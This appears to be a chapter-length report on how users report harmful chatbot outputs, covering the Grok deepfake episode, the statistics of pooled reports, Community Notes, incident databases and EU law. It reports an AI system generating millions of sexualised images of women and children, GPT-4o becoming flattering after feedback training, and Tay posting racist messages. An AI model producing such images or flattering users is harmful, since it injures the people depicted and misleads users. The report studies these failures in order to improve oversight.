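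Journalists, researchers and X users, including women who were depicted, raised concerns about Grok's sexualized images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes a woman who wrote under an image of herself on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had already responded to complaints with a public post about "lapses in safeguards".

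#### How many images Grok made

Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of all the images posted, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

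The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, counted men and children as well. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

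Neither total is a count of illegal images, because the centre's definition included people in swimwear and some adults may have asked for pictures of themselves. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the centre's definition is too broad to support that. Even if most of the images were lawful, a very large number of people would still have had grounds to complain.

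#### How quickly the companies acted

X and xAI say they learned of the problem with sexualised deepfakes on 28 December and began searching for offending content that day, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 8 January, xAI blocked requests for these deepfakes through Grok's public account and limited image generation there to paying users. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January. The commissioner called a response that took more than ten days insufficient.

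All 4.4 million images in the *Times* count came after the date the companies say they knew. Public complaints had already served as a warning by then. Switching the feature off on 28 December would have prevented nearly all of the abuse in that count, and the companies didn't need millions more reports to do so.

People also had trouble getting particular images removed. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, could not get X to take down fake sexualised images of her, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. An American rule requiring removal within 48 hours had not yet taken effect. Commenters under another altered photo wrote that they had reported it as a breach of EU law more than 24 hours earlier, but heise online could not verify this (*X fails to intervene*). On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were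 still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. Nobody has published how many reports led to those removals, or how many offending images people in Canada could have reported. But if they could have reported only one in a thousand of the three million sexualised images, that would still be 3,000 images. X seems to have found a small fraction of the images through reports, at best.

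X also said its new measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner objected that X hadn't said what number it had halved. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexual images and videos of well-known women that stayed on Grok's website until journalists asked about them.

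#### What regulators have found

On 11 June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He recommended suspending Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted his other recommendations, including annual outside audits. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) notes that the commissioner can't force them to comply. He left the case unresolved.

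Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside several questions about children, including how X handles complaints about material harmful to them.

The EU opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. The outcome was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle, who found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok.

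#### When the harmed person never sees the output

The images on X were unusually easy to find. Grok's separate app and website show a picture only to the person who made it, unless that person shares a link. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes the app and website had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reported. The children could hardly have reported those images without being told that the images existed.

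False statements can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the chatbot falsely says the applicant was convicted of theft. The employer believes the answer and hires someone else. The applicant would know the claim was false and have good reason to complain, but never sees it.

### Which harms user reports can catch

The best argument for user reporting is that users know things the provider doesn't and have standards of their own. The woman who wrote that she had given no permission supplied a fact that no classifier could have read from the picture. A Replika user knows whether a sexual message was welcome, and a patient may know that a suggested drug caused an allergic reaction last year. Providers could guess, but they would often be wrong, and guessing might offend or endanger people.

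The best argument against relying on user reports is that they fail when the user is the wrongdoer or can't tell that anything is wrong. Better reporting buttons and faster replies won't change this. Some of the worst outputs go unreported for these reasons, since people who want to hurt others avoid attention and users don't report a falsehood they believe.

Each argument is right about different harms:

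| Harm | Who could recognise it | Would they report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, threat or unwanted sexual message | The user | Often willing |
| Mistake in a field the user knows well | The user | Sometimes, if it seems worth the effort |
| Convincing but dangerous advice | An expert, or the user after it has done damage | Seldom in time |
| Flattery, delusion or dependence | Relatives, staff, or the user after recovering | Seldom while it is happening |
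| Help with a crime | The user | Almost never |
| Sexual image of a real person, posted publicly | The person depicted and bystanders | Often, but after others have seen it |
| The same image, kept private | Only its maker | Almost never |
| False accusation in someone else's chat | The person accused | Only if somebody tells them |

Even where user reporting works, the provider still has to check outputs itself. The women depicted had to say that they had not consented, but xAI could have refused requests to undress strangers in photographs without that information. Conger and colleagues needed only two AI models to identify sexualised images of women in bulk. A provider could run a similar check before posting each image, though it would wrongly block some images.

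A company should also consider the table when interpreting a fall in complaints. If people report fewer insults after an update, and the report button still works as before, the model has probably become less insulting. But the company learns almost nothing from an absence of reports about private sexual images or help with crime, because users would report few of those outputs however common they were.

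## Combining many users' reports, and false or coordinated ones

Someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot can't tell whether it was a one-off error or a fault that affects thousands of people. People who see the same social media post can compare reactions, but a chatbot usually writes each reply for one person. Evidence of a shared fault is therefore spread over many private conversations, and nobody can see the pattern until the reports are combined.

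Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations on a service with a billion conversations a day. A person who has ten conversations a day would see it about once in 27 years, but it would appear in 10,000 conversations every day across the service. If 1% of the people affected report it, the company gets 100 reports a day. A single report might be a mistake, but 100 similar ones every day probably aren't.

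The company still has to notice that the 100 reports are similar. If people also report 1 in 10,000 of all the other conversations, those 100 arrive among about 100,000 others.

### Grouping, counting and reproducing

Category menus are usually too coarse to reveal such a fault. Software can do better by converting each report's meaning into a list of numbers, so that similar reports get similar numbers. A common method, k-means, then starts with a set number of centres, assigns each report to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

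Anthropic's Clio system applies k-means clustering to batches of Claude conversations and has Claude label the groups, according to Dai and colleagues. Clio covers ordinary chats as well as bad ones, so it can reveal a new use of Claude without showing whether anyone objected to it. Grouping only user reports would show what people object to.

Small groups of reports also make a fault easier to detect. If reports arrive independently, a daily total typically varies by about its square root. A total of 100,000 varies by about 316, so 100 extra reports would not stand out. But if a group about children's medicine normally gets 25 reports a day, give or take 5, 100 extra would be obvious.

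Reports can jump even if the model hasn't become worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely people are to report the harm. Reports could double because twice as many parents asked about medicine during a flu outbreak, or because a newspaper told them where to complain. A company can check the first explanation against its usage figures. The second is harder to rule out, but publicity would probably also increase reports about older, known faults.

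Staff then try to reproduce the fault by running the reported prompts many times. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 conversations overall may affect one in five replies to a particular kind of question, and a group of reports helps staff identify that kind. For example, all the wrong doses may have followed prompts that gave the child's weight in pounds. If the error disappears when staff change only the unit, they have found the trigger, and they can later run the same prompts again to check the repair.

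In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) showed four specialists in responsible AI the summaries from a tool that automatically groups people's findings. The specialists had similar questions, asking which kinds of prompt people had tried and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a fix. Unless a team knows which kinds of prompt people tried, it can't tell whether an empty category is safe or untested.

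### Groups that report too much or too little

Some faults mostly hurt one group of people, but no single member of the group can see this. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test for such faults by comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users. A group that makes up 10% of users but sends 17.5% of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

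A group that is over-represented in reports may suffer more harm, or its members may just complain more readily. Let β be the factor by which the group is over-represented, and let *b* be the largest factor by which its ratio of reports to actual harm could exceed the average. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and members report at most 25% more readily than average, they suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

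The test runs as reports come in, and checking repeatedly for a pattern will eventually turn one up by chance. The researchers therefore use a sequential test, which limits the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group, however often they check. They also correct for the number of groups tested. On real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the test found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that first revealed the harm.

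A chatbot company could find the test harder to use because the company needs to know what share of its users belong to each group. Someone also has to estimate *b* from data other than the reports, perhaps by surveying users about harms they didn't report.

The test also can't detect harm to people who rarely report. If English speakers report 1% of dangerous replies and Igbo speakers report 0.1%, a fault equally common in both languages will look ten times rarer in Igbo. Translating the report form should help, but the only reliable remedy is to look for faults without relying on reports, by sampling conversations in each language or paying speakers to test the model.

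### Independent reports and coordinated campaigns

Once reports are grouped, the company needs to know how much evidence each one adds. Suppose 1 in 100 such groups contains a real violation, so the odds are 1 to 99 before counting any reports. Suppose also that a report is 30 times as likely to arrive if the violation is real. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 30.

| Evidence | Odds of a real violation | Probability |
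|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Two independent reports | 900 to 99 | 90% |
| Three independent reports | 27,000 to 99 | 99.6% |
| One report and any number of copies | 30 to 99 | 23% |

The last row assumes that the later reporters copied the first one without checking. They would have done so whether or not the violation was real, so their reports add no information. If a company mistook two copies for independent reports, it would be almost certain of a violation that still has only a 23% chance of being real.

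The company could estimate the figure of 30 from past cases. If people report 3% of real violations and 0.1% of acceptable replies, the ratio is 30. The company must also consider how many people did not send a report. At the 0.1% rate, 50 similar acceptable replies would rarely draw two mistaken reports, but 50 million would draw about 50,000, so just two reports about 50 million replies suggest nothing is wrong.

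Coordinated campaigns exploit systems that treat repeated reports of the same post as additional evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, where celebrities' fans publicly organised mass reporting to get critical posts taken down. If a platform hid any post after 50 reports, a campaign with 1,000 members could hide any post it chose.

A company can look for reports that arrive together, share wording or come from new accounts, and count them as one. But real faults also cause bursts of reports. Many of the people who complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 had probably seen other people's posts first. Some may then have tried the same prompt, and their results would be new evidence even though the idea was borrowed. Companies should therefore give less weight to a group of reports that shows signs of coordination, but not discard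 it.

For chatbots, trying to reproduce a reported fault is a better defence against coordinated false reports than trying to detect the campaign. The company often has the original conversation and can run the model again, so disproving a thousand false claims about what the model does takes little longer than disproving one. Re-running the model doesn't help when people campaign against a real output they dislike, such as a chatbot describing a gay couple as married. Staff then have to apply the company's rules to the reply and ignore the number of complaints.

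### Mistaken reports and reporters' records

Most false reports come from users acting on their own, not from coordinated campaigns. Some misunderstand the rules, and others report whatever annoys them. Zhang and colleagues mention research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for losing a match.

The calculation above treated all reporters alike, but a company can give more weight to those who are usually right. Suppose Ana reports 60% of the violations she sees and 2% of the acceptable replies, while Ben also reports 60% of violations but 30% of acceptable replies. Ana's report multiplies the odds of a violation by 30, and Ben's by only 2. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, her report raises the probability of a violation to 23%, and his raises it to 2%.

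In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate such records even when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several people to judge the same items, and it works in four steps:

1. Treat the majority's verdict on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each person's judgments with those verdicts to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error.
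3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more weight to people with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Sebastian Tschiatschek and colleagues adapted the idea to fake news in 2018. Their algorithm, Detective, sends a limited number of flagged stories to an expert and learns from the verdicts how accurate each user's flags are. It sometimes chooses a story mainly to learn more about the users who flagged it.

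Detective's approach seems more suitable for chatbots, because two users seldom judge the same private reply and staff can review a report without a second user. But someone who has sent one report in two years has almost no record. A sensible system would give new reporters average weight, adjust it slowly, and never let a poor record delay a report of immediate danger.

Weighting works well against careless reporters but less well against patient ones, who can build a good record with honest reports before sending a false one. It can also give less weight to people who are right when the majority is wrong, because the first step assumes that the majority is mostly correct.

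### When majorities and minorities disagree

For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion, then paid 84 other people to check the students' 164 reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. Most of the disagreement came from unclear writing, which a better reporting form might prevent.

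In a few cases, though, a majority vote would have discarded reports of harm that every member of the research team understood but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who made these reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers.

The opposite mistake happens when a majority reports a minority's acceptable speech, as when Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, offers a possible defence. Contributors write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic version of its algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

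predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub>

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. μ is the average rating, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*<sub>u</sub>, by the note's slant, *f*<sub>n</sub>. It is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, which lets it infer who tends to agree with whom without labels for who is on the left or the right.

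If only one side likes a note, the last term explains the praise and *i*<sub>n</sub> stays low. X publishes the note if *i*<sub>n</sub> exceeds a threshold, which is 0.40 in the basic version. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Two notes each get 100 ratings, and 95 of those are favourable:

| | Who likes the note | Slant (*f*<sub>n</sub>) | General helpfulness (*i*<sub>n</sub>) | Published? |
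|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | All 95 raters on one side, none of the 5 on the other | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Second note | 95% of the raters on each side | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

This leaves out a correction that pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, but it shows why recruiting more friends doesn't help the first note.

The notes that X publishes seem to be good. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But according to the same paper, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, and notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

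Other studies also find that the process is slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 hours to be rated helpful. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note got a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

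AI note writers, which X has allowed since July 2025, have shifted the bottleneck from writing notes to rating them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. People still write many of the notes that succeed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) found that on 41% of posts with a helpful note, people had written all the helpful ones.

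A chatbot company would have to remove personal details from a reply and then show it to many raters. That could be worthwhile for disputes about political bias, where hours of delay do little harm and agreement between opponents is informative, but it makes no sense for a reply that contains a threat or recommends a dangerous dose.

Requiring agreement between opposing sides can stop a majority from getting harmless speech removed, but it also rejects complaints that only a minority understands, so it doesn't help the minority reporters in Deng's study. To handle those complaints, a company needs reviewers who know the community concerned, or Dai and Gradu's test, which treats a concentration of reports from one group as a warning instead of a sign of bias. Discussion among users can also help. All the specialists who reviewed the WeAudit results found that the students' discussions added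 useful insights, and several thought the discussions could complement a majority vote by showing why people disagreed.

### Feedback that trains the model

False feedback can do more damage when a company uses it for training, because the model may then behave differently for everyone. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Users interacted with it in ways its developers hadn't expected, and Microsoft shut it down after it began posting racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours.

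Modern chatbots don't usually learn from each conversation as it happens, so the company has time to check the feedback first. It can limit each account's influence, so that a thousand clicks from one person count no more than a single click. But limits don't stop a large group of accounts, and they don't help when the clicks are sincere, as they apparently were when feedback made GPT-4o more flattering. Testing the retrained model before release, with the old version ready to restore, helps with both problems because it examines what the model learned regardless of who gave the feedback, but only if the test covers the relevant behaviour.

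Safety reports are best kept out of automatic training altogether. A person should decide what a report proves before it changes the model.

### Users who investigate together

Users sometimes find and test a pattern without the company's help. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 such cases and described four phases: somebody notices a problem, tells others, tests explanations with them, and seeks a remedy.

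One case began in September 2020, when a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The site's automatic preview showed only him, even after he flipped the picture. Thousands of people joined in. One posted a tall image with the politicians Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell in either position. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so the tester swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but promised to rely on it less and give users more control.

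A 2019 complaint about the same software had almost no effect. The preview of a news picture had cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men, but very few people joined the discussion and hardly anyone ran tests.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee attention either. Small businesses suspected that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They discussed it on Yelp's own forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but nobody proved the bias and the lawsuits failed. Users of the travel site Booking.com proved that a hotel with the worst possible marks still scored 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum and could only mention it in their reviews, so the discovery got little publicity. The company eventually changed the scoring. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case drew more attention because the businesses had more at stake and, unlike the hotel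 guests, could talk to one another.

The researchers found these cases by searching the news and social media, so the sample probably contains few that everyone ignored and can't be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about the complaints over ChatGPT's flattery, which spread because the examples were funny and nearly everyone could produce one. Complaints about a fault that affects a few people in an unremarkable way won't spread like that.

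Organised audits are meant to find less obvious faults. WeAudit, the system that Deng's students used, shows the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to much better-quality pictures for "Indian people". Of the 164 reports, 74% included such a comparison. An ordinary chatbot user, who sees one answer to one question, would have missed many of these problems.

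WeAudit also showed students which topics others had already covered. Twelve of the 45 students said this encouraged them to explore other topics, but race and gender still accounted for 69% of the groups they named as affected. All ten industry specialists who reviewed the reports found them useful, but they had to imagine using the reports at work, so the study doesn't show that such audits lead to fixes.

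Park and colleagues, some of whom had worked on WeAudit, later added AI assistants that suggest attacks, spot possible failures and draft reports. In a test, 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, and the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the assistants' judgments and drafts with few changes. That weakens the case for involving users, who are useful because they notice what software misses. If many auditors accept the same assistant's opinion, their reports are also less independent and deserve less weight when a company combines them.

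### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect reports of harm involving any AI system. Anyone can submit a case to the database, while the OECD monitor gathers news stories automatically. Both keep a public record of cases that a company might prefer people forgot, and outsiders can use them to compare harms across companies.

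They are much less useful for finding a fault in one model. Dai and colleagues give the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The entry records misuse by the police but contains little information about how the software behaves.

Counts of entries in incident databases can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2 entries described one person each, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised warnings or statistics about large numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of recorded cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure measures the change in risk without an estimate of how many more people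 were discussing self-harm with chatbots.

The databases have the same problem of unequal access as a company's own reports. They depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a person suing the company. Its researchers also expect the databases to under-count emotional dependence, which builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report.

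Companies hold better records of their own systems, but outsiders usually can't see them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Even if companies shared more, people would have to agree on what a report is for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a choice between collecting enough detail to explain the cause and only identifying cases that deserve investigation. Identifying cases seems more realistic for the public, since users can describe what happened but seldom know why.

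### Sharing one report with several companies

Some faults affect several companies' models. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may also work on competing chatbots, but a person who reports it to one company has no reason to expect the others to hear about it.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared system for reporting such flaws, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. They wanted a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company affected.

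A year later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented a working version in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, and a form from the research organisation MITRE had 53. People who send reports wanted short forms, but people who receive them wanted more detail. Many AI researchers didn't know the companies had reporting channels.

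The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, they can download the finished report or send it to several companies, databases and security agencies at once.

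The researchers improved the form by watching security specialists use it to report real flaws. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. When a report goes to more companies, more people learn about a weakness before it is repaired, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could benefit.

Flaw reports and pooled complaints suit different problems. If one person can reliably make a chatbot reveal private data, a single report showing how is enough to act on. But if a chatbot gives slightly worse career advice to people with foreign names, no single conversation can prove it. Dai and colleagues argue that flaw-reporting systems mostly handle problems one at a time, while their proposed system would combine ordinary users' experiences and act on the pattern. They know of no public system of that kind in mainstream use for AI.

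### The objection that users are doing unpaid safety work

All these methods depend on mostly unpaid people to improve a product that a company sells. In the example at the start, the company receives about 100,000 reports a day. If each takes a minute to write, users contribute nearly 1,700 hours a day, equal to the work of about 208 full-time workers. They may also have to read something upsetting before they can report it.

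Organised audits take much more effort. Students in Deng's study explored an average of five sets of prompts per report, and some of the most valuable reports came from people who had tried many prompts but submitted few reports. Paying only for finished reports would therefore underpay careful work. But one specialist in the study pointed out that paying for time invites people to pretend to work.

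One reply is that users want to be able to report. The social media users Zhang and colleagues interviewed found flagging tiring and sometimes worried about their privacy, but they strongly believed that platforms must offer it, and some saw it as a right. Removing the report button to spare people the work would leave them with the same harmful outputs and no way to report them.

Participants may also benefit. Four months after the WeAudit study, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said the study had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm. The researchers had sent the survey only to the 37 students who were interested in follow-up activities, so those who answered were probably keener than the rest. Shen and colleagues warn that rewards could weaken the motives that already lead people to investigate, and a bounty for each report would attract false reports.

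These replies are convincing for an occasional flag, which takes a few seconds and may help the user who sends it. They are much weaker for an hour of systematic testing, which companies already pay other people to do. Deng and colleagues argue that companies should pay users for that work, including time spent on prompts that reveal nothing, and should protect them from disturbing material. The replies also don't justify a company cutting its own testing because users will find the faults for free.

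Payment wouldn't settle who decides which problems get fixed. Several specialists in the WeAudit study said they would prioritise findings that surprised other users, and one explained that such findings might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this puts protecting the company's reputation ahead of protecting the people harmed. They suggest that users should also be able to organise independently, so that they have some influence when a company doesn't act on their reports.

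## What laws and app stores require of reporting systems

Companies decide most details of their reporting tools, but some laws and app-store rules require a way to complain and specify what must happen next. How much these rules help depends on the output. In Europe and the United States, a woman whose altered photo appears under her post on X can demand an answer. A father whose chatbot recommended an adult dose for his two-year-old has far weaker rights, and a job applicant whom a chatbot falsely called a thief in an employer's private chat has almost none in practice.

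Most of this difference exists because lawmakers wrote most notice rules for content that users post and a service stores, whereas a chatbot's reply comes from the provider and usually has one reader.

| Rule | Who must comply | Time limit | Does it cover a private chatbot reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that store users' content | No fixed limit | Unsettled |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Mainly services where users post content | 48 hours to remove an intimate image | Usually not |
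| China's generative AI measures | Services that generate content for the public | The provider sets and publishes its own | Yes |
| Google Play's AI policy | Android apps that generate content | None | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days for the developer's own report, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only as part of a very serious incident |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems and the most capable general models | Depends on the system and the harm | Yes, if it causes a serious incident |

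### Notices under the Digital Services Act

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (final Council text) requires all hosting services, which store information for their users, to accept online notices from anyone, including people without an account. A notice is a report of allegedly illegal content. The reporting form must let people explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, supply their name and email address, and state that they are reporting in good faith. People reporting child sexual abuse material can leave out their name and email address.

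The provider must confirm receipt of the notice, make a decision, and tell the reporter the outcome and how to challenge it. It must also disclose any use of automation. The Act requires the provider to decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" but sets no fixed deadline. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements* lists questions this wording leaves open, such as whether a platform must consider every member state's laws.

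A host is generally not liable for users' illegal content that it doesn't know about. A notice counts as knowledge if it makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, and a host that then does nothing can lose its protection.

The Act adds duties for online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' content to the public. Most small companies are exempt. Both the poster and the person who reported the content get at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and software alone can't decide the appeal. Either can then go to an independent dispute body. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

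After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. They have to consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, the sender's intention. Considering the share protects a campaigner who sends 20 bad notices among 1,000 good ones. But the rule applies to repeat offenders, so it would do little against 1,000 fans who each send one false notice.

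Trusted flaggers are organisations whose notices platforms must handle first, as long as the notices fall within the flagger's field. The platform still decides whether to act on each notice. A national regulator grants the status to applicants that have expertise in illegal content, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly figures on their notices, and the regulator can withdraw the status if too many notices prove wrong.

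The first appointments of trusted flaggers started a public argument about free expression. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, argues that the concerns are only partly new, because they also reflect existing weaknesses in the framework that can lead to over-removal. A more basic limitation for chatbots is that trusted flaggers can't see private conversations. They could test a chatbot themselves and report what they found, but the service would have to prioritize those reports only if it counts as an online platform.

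### Using AI to write a notice

Few people know which law a post might break, so *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* tested whether language models could help them identify it. Participants in Germany each saw a feed of 12 invented posts on a site modelled on Facebook. Ten were harmless and two were illegal under German law, for example because they displayed banned symbols or offered drugs for sale. Participants had to choose the right legal provision, explain their choice and recommend what the platform should do.

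The final sample of 450 people was divided equally between three versions of the form. One gave no AI help, another had an assistant that recommended and justified a single provision, and the third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions and left the choice to the user. For each person with an assistant, the researchers made its advice correct on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

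| | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 3 min 24 s |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 3 min 56 s |

Wrong advice therefore reduced accuracy by about 41 percentage points among users of the single recommendation, compared with 8 points among users of the other assistant. The most damaging errors were plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. People found it easier to reject a provision unrelated to the post.

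On these figures, the single recommendation leads to more correct choices if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time, and the arguments for and against do better above that. The exact threshold is uncertain because the difference between the two assistants when the AI was right could be due to chance.

Neither assistant reliably improved users' written explanations, which a notice also needs. Seeing arguments for and against did not make users more restrained either. When the AI suggested an offence that was too broad, 92% of users who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw a single recommendation, though this difference could also be due to chance. The experiment excluded some people for reporting harmless posts, so it is a poor guide to whether AI help would increase mistaken notices.

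### Whether a chatbot's reply counts as hosted content

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to children and to users' mental well-being.

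Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it remains unclear whether the chat function will receive its own designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because the Digital Services Act also covers systems related to the designated service.

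The designation doesn't settle whether someone can send a legal notice about a chatbot's reply. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* describes Article 16 as covering search engines, but Article 16 itself names only hosting services. OpenAI offers an Article 16 form, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the chat interface among the services it reports on. The form helps users, but neither it nor the letter proves that the law requires OpenAI to accept notices about private replies.

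The legal question is who provided the content, because the Act's rules on explaining removals refer to "information provided by the recipient of the service". Prompts and uploaded files clearly come from the user, and OpenAI stores them. OpenAI's model writes the reply, although one could argue that the user provides it too, since the user requested it and wants to keep the conversation. The argument for treating the reply as hosted content is stronger if the user publishes it through a shared link.

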